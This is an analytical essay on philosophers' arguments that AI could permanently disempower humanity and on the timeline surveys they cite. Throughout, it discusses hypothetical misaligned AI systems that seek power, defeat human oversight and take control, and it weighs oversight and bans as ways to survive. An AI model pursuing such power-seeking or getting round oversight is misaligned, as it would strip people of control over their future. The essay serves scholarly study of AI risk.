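# How philosophers defend the claim that dangerous AI could arrive within decades

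## What is the arrival premise, and what do philosophers offer in its support?

Some philosophers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) may permanently disempower humanity, leaving it unable to determine its own future. This includes both extinction and survival under the control of machines. Their arguments usually begin with the claim that people will be able to build AI powerful enough to take control. The next steps are that people will build it, that some of it will pursue goals its makers never intended, and that taking control will be a useful means to those goals. The first step often includes a date or period, such as "within decades," "by 2070," or "by the end of the century." This dated step is the arrival premise. It is a forecast about technology, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

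The clearest version comes from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2024 with a deadline written into every line. Slightly shortened, it goes:

1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by 2100.
3. If someone builds it, at least some of it will be misaligned, which means that it pursues goals other than those its designers wanted.
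4. If misaligned AI with this capability exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such AI tries, it will have succeeded by 2100.

The conclusion is that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100. The argument is deductively valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Dung also invites readers to assign probabilities to the premises. The probability that all five hold is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, because humanity could lose control in other ways, for instance if a terrorist group released an AI system on purpose.

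### What Dung's first premise claims

The word "capable" appears twice in the first premise, with a different meaning each time. For Dung, an AI is capable of disempowering humanity if it would succeed if it tried. In the same sense, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating Dung, because Carlsen would win if he tried, even though he might choose to lose. On a weaker reading, a system would count as capable if it had a non-negligible chance of success. Dung rejects that reading because the paper's intended conclusion is that AI will disempower humanity, not merely that it might.

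Because the definition includes success, the fifth premise is, as Dung says, very close to a tautology. The first premise, the arrival premise, is therefore a claim about who would win a contest between humanity and a hostile AI, as well as a prediction about engineering. Someone who expected highly intelligent machines by 2060 but thought that armies, courts and off-switches would contain them would have to reject it.

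Humanity is "capable of building" such AI by 2100 if trying would produce it by then. Because humanity is not a single agent, Dung defines trying as states, companies and other key actors putting a sufficiently high level of effort into building the AI and a sufficiently low level into stopping it. A worldwide ban would therefore make the second premise false without affecting the first. The definition risks making the first premise trivial, since "sufficiently high" could mean "whatever it takes". The 2100 deadline avoids this by limiting how much effort is possible, and whether any realistic amount would be enough is an open question.

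Dung chooses the year 2100 as a compromise and does not derive it. A later year would make the premise easier to believe, while an earlier one would make the conclusion more alarming, and 2100 is near enough that children born now would probably live to see the outcome. But the other premises need time between the AI's arrival and the deadline. Part of Dung's case for the second is that know-how and cheap hardware will spread until many states, companies and eventually private citizens could build dangerous AI. The fifth requires the takeover to be complete by 2100. If dangerous AI arrived in December 2099, the first premise would be true but the conclusion could still be false. Dung acknowledges this difficulty for the fifth premise and replies that the AI will probably arrive early enough, and that a takeover shortly after 2100 would contradict the argument's wording but not its main point.

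Dung holds that many kinds of powerful AI (PAI) would be enough to pose the danger. PAI need only surpass humans in some domains that confer great power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is superior to humans in all or nearly all cognitive capacities, such as memory, planning and reasoning. Dung defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly superior across the same range, with a gap like the one between humans and dogs. Every superintelligence is an AGI and every AGI is a PAI, so PAI is at least as likely to arrive within decades as either of the other two.

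The main reason is an analogy. Humans control the fate of other mammals because of human cognitive advantages, and Dung expects that anything with a comparable advantage over humans would control our fate in the same way. Machines would also have practical advantages, since signals travel faster in chips than in neurons, software does not tire, and the computing power used to train a model can then run hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of it. People may also voluntarily give such systems control of infrastructure and weapons. None of this depends on the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI able to improve AI will set off rapidly accelerating growth in machine intelligence. The qualifier "many kinds" matters, however, because a program that beat every human at hacking but was useless at everything else would meet the definition of PAI, and it is far from obvious that such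 a program could defeat humanity.

Dung's premise requires only PAI, but the evidence Dung gives is for AGI, which is harder to achieve. Dung argues that larger versions of current language models may well reach AGI, since performance has so far improved with scale on virtually every task of interest. There should be enough computing power for much larger models, since the researcher Ajeya Cotra projects that the amount available for training a frontier model will grow roughly ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. If scaling fails, Dung argues, there is still time for some other breakthrough, because 77 years remained before the 2100 deadline at the time of writing, more than the 67 that had passed since the field was founded in 1956.

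Dung calls this case tentative. Because technology is hard to predict, Dung argues, we should be neither certain that AGI will come by 2100 nor extremely confident that it will not. That is fair, but it supports less than the first premise asserts. Dung concludes only that readers should place a "significant probability" on the premise, which is itself stated without qualification. The conclusion and the premise match only if the argument is read probabilistically.

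### From "within centuries" to "soon"

Other philosophers use similar words for very different periods. The first premise of Chalmers's argument for superintelligence, in *The Singularity* (2010), is that there will be human-level AI "before long", absent defeaters. Human-level means at least as intelligent as an average human, and Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries. AI more intelligent than any human follows "soon after", meaning within decades, and superintelligence within decades of that. Chalmers chose the long period because enthusiasts had been naming specific years. I. J. Good, the statistician who described an intelligence explosion in 1965, predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030.

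"Defeaters" are whatever prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. Chalmers does not count everything that would stop superintelligence as a defeater, since that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. The exception for defeaters makes Chalmers's premise easier to defend than Dung's. A nuclear war that ended technical progress would not make Chalmers's premise false, whereas Dung counts the possibility of such a war as a reason for less confidence in arrival by 2100 (though Dung lets readers who have no view on such disasters assume they won't happen).

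The main support that philosophy itself provides for the arrival premise is Chalmers's emulation argument. It starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of law-governed parts. The next premise is that people will before long be able to emulate this machine, simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Such an emulation would be AI, so there will be AI before long unless something prevents it.

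Philosophers have objected to each step. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the AI in question need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If the brain uses unusual quantum processes, or processes that follow no symbolic rules, engineers could use them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system that merely acted superintelligently would still transform the world. The remaining objection relies on a strong dualism, in which non-physical processes direct the brain and cannot be copied. Chalmers finds little evidence for this view but does not consider the matter settled.

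The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

Both arguments are decent reasons to think that human-level AI is possible, but they provide almost no evidence about when it will arrive. "Much faster than evolution" is compatible with ten thousand years, and the "before long" in the emulation argument rests only on the general progress of science. This matters little as long as "before long" means within centuries. Chalmers based his narrower expectations on personal judgement. In 2010, he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised if it came within three decades, or by about 2040. He distrusted extrapolation from hardware because he thought the missing piece was software, and he conceded that every path to AI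 had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

A much nearer deadline appears in Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns "APS systems", AI with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer great power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, with the help of a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents reasonably well what gaining power over humans would bring about. The argument has six premises, all with the deadline 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

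1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, with high impact, say more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
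5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The six figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises in the report. If the other five original figures stay fixed, the total is proportional to the probability of arrival. Certainty about arrival would raise the total from 5% to about 8%, and a 10% chance of arrival would lower it to 0.8%. Carlsmith calls a probability of arrival below 10% "weirdly confident".

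Carlsmith's 65% can't be used as an estimate for Dung's first premise, even though Dung's definition of PAI closely follows Carlsmith's "advanced capability". An APS system need not be able to defeat anyone. Carlsmith set the bar low on purpose, and admits that some systems above it might not be very threatening even in large numbers. Carlsmith addresses whether their power-seeking would overcome human resistance in the fifth premise, and assigns it 40%. Dung includes that question in the arrival premise, which makes the premise less probable, but Dung's later deadline makes it more probable.

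Carlsmith's formulation is still in use. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the six premises with the same deadline and calls the first "Possibility". Thorstad, a critic of the argument, notes that one could challenge Possibility on technological grounds, but instead disputes the claim that AI with many different goals would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

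Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the case for catastrophic risk for other philosophers. They write that humanity "may soon" share the world with a new kind of highly capable thinking thing. They address how soon only in a footnote, where they cite a survey of AI researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus and a comparison of published timelines, and add that AI has historically been hard to forecast. Later in the article they restate Chalmers's argument and keep his phrase "before long", but leave out the stipulation that it means centuries. A reader who has already seen "soon" will naturally take it to mean decades. They also count the past decade's advances in deep learning in favour of the premise, a kind of evidence that Chalmers did not have in 2010.

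Bales (2024) makes a weaker claim in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, that AI could improve radically in the coming decades. Two feedback loops make this more than a bare possibility, since AI tools may help people build better AI and profits from AI may fund more research. Bales grants that diminishing returns could weaken both loops.

The forecast periods have also shortened. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) open by observing that many researchers and decision-makers expect AGI within ten years. They report this as other people's belief, and themselves assert that AI will probably keep advancing quickly. The required level of ability has also changed slightly. AGI here must be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity, whereas Dung had earlier required superiority in nearly all of them.

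In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) work with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise gives a date. According to Svarc's commentary, *Defending Alignment*, the paper restricts its analysis to the next few thousand years.

| Author | Year | Date or period | Level of AI | Evidence cited for the timing |
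|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | 2010 | within centuries | human-level AI | emulation and evolutionary arguments |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | by 2070 (65%) | APS systems | Cotra's model, Metaculus, expert survey, personal forecast |
| Dung | 2024 | by 2100 | some kinds of PAI | progress of language models, scaling laws, Cotra's model |
| Bales and colleagues | 2024 | "soon" | human-level AI or beyond | researcher survey, Metaculus, comparison of timelines |
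| Bales | 2024 | coming decades (possible) | AI better than humans in many domains | recent progress, feedback loops, a review of expert views |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 2025 | within ten years (as others' belief) | AGI | Cotra's model, researcher survey, measured AI progress, company leaders' statements |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 2026 | a few thousand years | extremely powerful AI | no near date to support |

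### Where the evidence comes from

Very little in the last column is philosophy apart from Chalmers's two arguments, which support a period of centuries. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) is a partial exception because it reports an expert poll that the two philosophers ran themselves in 2012 and 2013, though the answers they collected were still other people's opinions. Dung does more than pass on forecasts, and contrasts this approach with Carlsmith's use of "second-order" evidence such as surveys. But Dung's reasoning draws on benchmark results and scaling laws from machine-learning research, together with Cotra's projection.

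The papers also rely on the same few sources. Cotra's model appears in three rows of the table, surveys by the AI researcher Katja Grace and colleagues in three, and Metaculus in two. When several philosophers give similar timelines, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be.

Carlsmith, who gives the best-known dated version of the argument, is the most candid about not arguing for the date. The report argues at length for the premises about incentives, alignment and loss of control, but offers only a few quick data points on the likelihood of APS systems by 2070. One of them is Cotra's estimate, which is a little over 65% for the same year. Carlsmith's own 65% rests mainly on a personal forecast that is "not discussed in this report", and readers with other forecasts are welcome to use their own numbers.

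Bales gives a reason for such reticence: the likelihood of an AI takeover turns on empirical questions that philosophers are often "poorly placed" to answer. They can still clarify what the premise means and what level of AI would satisfy it, which the forecasts they borrow don't settle. Cotra's model is about "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The 2017 survey that Carlsmith cites asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither milestone is the ability to defeat humanity, so a separate argument is needed to connect them to it. Dung uses the comparison to other mammals, and Carlsmith uses the fifth premise, to which he assigns a probability of 40%.

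## Does the argument need a date?

Carlsmith put the year 2070 into all six premises, but also wrote that the main arguments "don't actually require" dangerous AI to arrive within any particular period. Carlsmith included the year to remind readers that they or their children can expect to live to see whether the claims are true. If Carlsmith is right, objections to short timelines weaken the argument less than they seem to, because a defender can make it without a date.

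How much the argument needs a date depends on what it is used for. The date has different effects on whether the argument is valid, whether its conclusion is likely, and whether it gives anyone a reason to act now.

Dung's argument doesn't need a date to be valid. If we delete "by 2100" from every line, it still follows that humanity will at some point permanently lose control of its future. The deletion also removes the only way the last premise could fail, which was for a takeover to begin before the deadline and finish after it. But the date has to be removed from the conclusion as well as the premises. If someone pressed about timelines says only that "people will build such AI eventually", and still concludes that humanity will lose control this century, their argument is invalid. Without a deadline, "capable of building" may also come to mean little more than "physically possible",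 a problem that the date had prevented.

### The argument over a few thousand years

Cappelen and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a distant limit of a few thousand years, though they add that their points also apply to shorter periods. The arrival premise is much easier to defend on this scale. Some critics hold that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such doubts may matter more for the next few decades than for millennia. If a missing ingredient took 200 years to find, the delay would defeat a premise with a limit of 2070 but not one with a limit of 4000. Only a lasting barrier, such as a technical plateau, would defeat the long-range version.

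The long time frame also makes it harder for humanity to survive once such AI is possible. A ban on dangerous research would have to hold for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues observe that accidents have changed the course of technology before, as when the Hindenburg disaster ended airship development, but none of the changes they cite has lasted a thousand years. If people instead rely on oversight to detect and disable hostile systems, their methods have to be nearly perfect, because small risks from many systems add up unless they are perfectly correlated.

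If extremely powerful AI had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, independently of other years, the chance of destruction would be about 5% over 50 years, 63% over 1,000 years and 95% over 3,000. These figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant. If it instead started at 0.1% and halved every century, the total would never rise above about 13%.

The long-range argument therefore depends on whether the risk falls quickly enough. Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that AI will help people make AI safer, but they expect progress to be uneven, with new capabilities sometimes appearing before safety methods catch up. Enough of these dangerous periods would make destruction probable. They also think that developers who achieve safety will trade some of it for more power. This is a good reason to expect dangerous periods, but a much weaker reason to expect them to stay equally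 dangerous for three thousand years, when AI is only about seventy years old.

In a related criticism of the paper, Svarc argued that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since rival states have conflicting goals and usually don't destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that deterrence works between states because their power is comparable, and that over thousands of years states do run a serious risk of causing extinction. But if war could well end humanity within that period anyway, a high probability of doom over the same period is weaker evidence of how much risk AI adds. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could subtract the other causes of destruction, but they don't do the calculation.

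Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of doom without using a date. They list four ways humanity could survive: a technical plateau, a ban, AI whose goals give it no reason to destroy humanity, and successful oversight. The probability of doom is the probability that all four fail, with each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the probability of doom is 6.25%. It rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues consider the last estimate too confident and think the risk is significant, for instance at least 5%.

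In a commentary, Dung objects that the list may leave out ways to survive, such as a world in which many superhuman AI systems keep one another in check. The method would then give only an upper bound on the probability of doom. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, since few people stay away for a reason that isn't on the list. The comparison is unconvincing over the next three thousand years, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no similar experience of what could happen over such a long period.

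Dung proposes combining this upper bound with a lower bound from arguments for doom, which leave out other routes to catastrophe. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. This holds even when the lower bound is for 2100 and the upper bound is for the next few thousand years, because doom by the earlier date can't be more probable than doom by the later one. But the different dates make the range between the bounds hard to interpret. If someone estimated at least 5% by 2100 and at most 60% over millennia, the gap might come from scenarios that one method missed or from the extra centuries.

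### What a date adds

Carlsmith's 5% and the 6.25% above are close in size but cover very different periods. If the 6.25% were spread evenly over 3,000 years, the risk in any given half-century would be about 0.1%, roughly a fiftieth of Carlsmith's figure. Cappelen and colleagues would not spread it evenly, since they also argue that AI with roughly human-level intelligence will come soon. But that claim about timing relies on the same evidence about scaling as the dated arguments. The undated calculation doesn't show how much of the risk falls in this century.

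A date such as 2070 means that the conclusion concerns people who are already alive. The date matters even to someone who is sure of doom. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that if every way of surviving is going to fail, humanity should try to slow AI progress, because two thousand more years of human life would be worth a great deal, whatever happened at the end of them. But they add that sophisticated AI might also protect humanity from other threats.

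Dates also affect what people should do now. If dangerous AI were a thousand years away, later generations could do the safety research with better knowledge of what they were dealing with. Present priorities depend on how the time until arrival compares with the time needed to prepare, and preparation can be slow. Carlsmith compares it to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national and international leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse in 2021. If AI needed as much preparation, even a forecast of arrival in 2150 would be a reason to start immediately.

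The case for acting urgently can be made without claiming that dangerous AI will arrive soon. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, raises a difficulty for the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. If the danger from AI builds up slowly, no single year of development will break the rule. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem but think an ideal decision-maker could solve it. Each year of development embeds AI more deeply in society and makes further development harder to stop, so the decision-maker should count those later effects when judging the present year. On this view, people may have to act long before dangerous AI arrives, because the chance to stop it will disappear first. But this argument still depends on timing, since it needs evidence that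 some point of no return is near.

Finally, a dated premise can be shown to be wrong, as Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 was. Events in our lifetimes could confirm a forecast about the next few thousand years, but they couldn't refute it. Carlsmith's dates provide a weaker test than they might seem to, since Carlsmith concedes that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, and one failure would not refute a forecast of 65%. Still, if nothing like an APS system existed by 2070, people who had said 10% would have some reason to feel vindicated.

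### How the date changes the probability

Carlsmith's six credences from 2021, including 65% for arrival, multiply to about 5%. A reader who doubts short timelines might lower the 65% to 20%, which reduces the total to about 1.6%. A reader who expects AI soon might raise the 65% to 95% and get about 7.5%. On these figures the argument doesn't depend very heavily on the arrival premise, since even the doubter gets a one-in-sixty chance of existential catastrophe within fifty years. The other premises matter at least as much. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for all the premises together, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

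The calculation is too simple, however, because it holds the other five factors fixed. The words "by 2070" apply to every premise, and each later credence is an average over the different years in which APS systems might arrive. If *T* is the year in which building them becomes feasible, and *C* is a catastrophe by 2070 of the kind that the six premises describe, then

$$P(C) = \sum_{t \le 2070} P(T = t) \times P(C \mid T = t)$$

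Carlsmith's last five credences multiply to about 7.9%, which is the average of the second term weighted by how likely Carlsmith thinks each arrival year is. Someone with a different timeline should weight the years differently. A person who gives arrival by 2070 a 20% chance will probably expect it late in the period, if it comes by then, while someone who gives it a 95% chance will probably expect it early.

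The arrival year affects the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones, because it determines how long safety researchers have had. Carlsmith remarks in passing that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on the problem. But researchers would have had that long only if APS systems arrived close to 2070, and would have had just 14 years if they arrived in 2035. If the dangerous systems arrived early, though, they would probably resemble existing ones, so researchers could learn more about them from experiments on today's AI.

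The date of arrival also affects how many actors can build such systems, and therefore the fourth premise, that some deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage. Carlsmith expects the number of capable actors to grow once the first has succeeded, unless someone actively prevents it. The more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is reckless or overconfident. A late arrival leaves fewer years before 2070 for their number to grow. But if hardware has become cheap and know-how has spread by then, many others may be close behind the first. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

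The table shows how such changes could affect the total. The second, fifth and sixth premises keep Carlsmith's values throughout. The changed figures for the third and fourth premises are invented for illustration.

| Case | Arrival by 2070 | Safe AI much harder to build | Damaging power-seeking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 40% | 65% | 5.1% |
| Late arrival, nothing else changed | 20% | 40% | 65% | 1.6% |
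| Early arrival, nothing else changed | 95% | 40% | 65% | 7.5% |
| Late arrival, more safety research | 20% | 30% | 65% | 1.2% |
| Late arrival, more safety research, more builders | 20% | 30% | 80% | 1.5% |
| Early arrival, less safety research | 95% | 55% | 65% | 10.3% |

If only the first premise changes, the risk under the early forecast is almost five times the risk under the late one. Also adjusting for safety research raises this to nearly nine times. Adding more builders to the late case almost cancels the benefit of the extra research.

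The fifth premise depends on the deadline too. Carlsmith's threshold for serious damage is a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and disempowering humanity would take much more than that. AI that arrived in 2068 would have two years to get from that level of damage to disempowering humanity. Carlsmith says only that later deadlines would raise the estimates, but one way they could is by allowing more time for a takeover. So a late arrival lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2070 partly by making the world safer and partly by pushing some catastrophes past the deadline, where they aren't counted.

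The speed of change matters as well as the date. In another commentary on the survival stories, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that rapid automation could cause enough unrest to lead to a ban on further AI research. Cappelen and colleagues reply that unrest over machines has usually led to delays rather than permanent bans, with exceptions such as New Jersey's continuing ban on drivers pumping their own petrol. They add that rapid automation would make AI harder to remove from the economy, and they do not know which effect would be stronger.

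### Gradual and accumulative risk

So far the argument has assumed that dangerous AI arrives at a particular moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose power without a sudden jump in AI capability or AI systems coordinating to seize power. None of its six main claims includes a date. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. As AI replaces that work, people lose the economic power their wages gave them, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse.

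This account needs a weaker claim about how fast AI progresses, but not about how far. Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will become more competitive than people in almost all the roles people have in society, including decision-making, art and companionship. This is close to the milestone in the survey that Carlsmith cites, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers. It also requires broader abilities than PAI, which has to surpass humans only in some powerful domains. Someone who expects AI to remain bad at much human work until 2100 therefore has a reason to doubt this account too.

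If the conclusion has a deadline, a gradual loss of human influence may even require AI to arrive earlier than a sudden takeover would. Suppose people take 40 years to lose their influence once machines can outcompete them. For humanity to be powerless by 2070, the machines would have to be ready by 2030, whereas a sudden takeover could begin in the 2060s. But the gradual process can start before AI is fully capable. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to take over. A widespread belief in short timelines could therefore weaken the position of human workers before the technology exists.

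*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also relaxes the requirement on capability. The paper contrasts "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI ends or cripples humanity, with "accumulative" risk. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment don't require AGI or superintelligence. The main illustration is a scenario set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

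Kasirzadeh does not present the year 2040 as a forecast, says that the timing of such developments is uncertain, and draws the path to collapse on a time axis without units. The path includes partial recoveries, so the argument must replace the arrival premise with a claim about rates, namely that AI will do damage faster than societies can repair it, and for long enough to bring them to the point of collapse. This claim could be false even if every harm in the scenario occurred. The scenario describes how the harms might reinforce one another but provides no measurements of either rate. Accumulative risk thus avoids the difficulty of predicting AGI but still requires a prediction of how resilient societies will be.

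Vredenburgh suggested that slow risks of this kind might not fit the survival-story model, and Cappelen and colleagues reply that the model's long time frame allows it to include them. If fairly weak AI drove humanity to extinction over several hundred years, they would not count this as a technical plateau, because the AI had proved powerful enough to cause extinction in the time available. In their model, a longer period therefore makes the arrival premise easier to satisfy, both because developers have more time to build extremely powerful AI and because weaker AI counts as extremely powerful when it has more time to cause extinction.

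## What do surveys of AI researchers and forecasters show?

Philosophers who cite a source for the arrival premise often cite a survey, and two dates recur. Müller and Bostrom reported an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, which Bales and colleagues cite, gave an even chance by 2047. The dates are close, but the two teams define HLMI differently. For Müller and Bostrom, HLMI can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For Grace and colleagues, HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much harder standard to meet.

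Both milestones differ from the powerful AI (PAI) in Dung's argument. PAI could exist long before machines that beat people at every task, so Grace and colleagues' date for HLMI is, if anything, a late estimate for PAI.

### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take their survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) replied. They invited participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. AGI conference participants sent 72 of the replies, more than any other group. Walsh (2017) objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts and that AGI researchers might be predisposed to early dates. The AGI group did give an earlier median date for an even chance than the most cited authors,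 2040 compared with 2050. When Walsh surveyed a broader range of AI experts using the same definition, their median was 2061.

People who consider the question confused may also refuse to answer it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research for decades, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. None suggested that non-respondents were more sceptical, but three answers are too few to settle much. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year. About 4% did so for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. Counting them as later than any year would probably push the 90% date beyond the published 2075.

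Grace and colleagues sampled more systematically, writing to everyone they could reach who had recently published at leading AI venues. They report their first survey, from 2016, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues 2017), and those of 2022 and 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues 2025). In each survey, they asked some respondents the main question in terms of tasks and others in terms of occupations.

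| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance: every task | Even chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

In a separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine-learning researchers gave an even chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every or almost every task humans can do now. So until 2022, researchers at the main machine-learning conferences gave fairly steady answers about tasks.

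With a response rate of 15%, the results could be heavily biased. Grace (2025) replies in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that the rate is normal for a survey of this size, that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, so most were not enthusiasts for the topic. The clearest known bias makes the forecast dates later, because people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and expected HLMI sooner. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia gave an even chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those educated in North America. Seniority and citation counts did not predict respondents' dates.

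### How three answers become one curve

Each respondent gave only three points on a probability distribution, in one of two ways. Half gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two parameters, $k$ and $\theta$. If respondent $i$ gave probability $p_{ij}$ for time $t_{ij}$, they chose the parameters that minimise

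$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(p_{ij}-G(t_{ij};k_i,\theta_i)\right)^2$$

where $G$ is the gamma curve's probability that the event has happened by a given time. To combine $n$ respondents, they averaged the fitted probabilities at each date:

$$\bar{F}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(t;k_i,\theta_i)$$

The headline date, 2047, is the year when this average reaches 50%. It is neither the date the typical researcher named nor the average of the dates researchers named.

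A curve with two adjustable parameters generally can't match all three of a respondent's answers exactly, and sometimes it misses badly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, gives the example of a respondent who thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, while the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can represent the view that HLMI will never come only by placing it extremely far in the future. But when Adamczewski substituted curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

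The choice of average makes a much bigger difference. Suppose half of a group is almost certain that an event will happen by 2100 and the other half is almost certain that it won't. The mean probability is 50%, although nobody in the group thinks the chances are even. Adamczewski found a similar split in the answers about occupations for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The date of 2116 therefore largely reflects this split, and few people may have forecast it themselves.

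Adamczewski prefers to use the median probability for each year, but with very low confidence that this is an improvement. Using the median and weighting the task and occupation questions equally gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The respondents disagreed widely, which these figures don't show. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%.

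### Why do tasks get 2047 and occupations 2116?

The 69-year gap between the two questions is the strangest result of the 2023 survey. An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation better and more cheaply too, so the automation of occupations should not come later. Yet Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three surveys. The untreated answers, before any fitting or averaging across people, show it as well:

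| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

One suggestion is that people read the occupation question as being about adoption. Firms and governments might take decades to replace workers whom machines could already outperform. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, explain the later date in this way, saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That is a mistake, because both questions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have made the same mistake, but nobody has shown how many. (The RAND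 review is poor evidence about how people read the question, since language models drafted most of its text.)

Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Among respondents given fixed periods, the mean probability within 20 years was about 35% for tasks and 12% for occupations. If the two events are really the same, the figure for occupations has to be at least 35% multiplied by the probability of no disruption. That probability could then be no higher than about 35%, so researchers on average would have to think a major disruption to science within two decades was at least 65% likely, which few people who plan research careers can believe.

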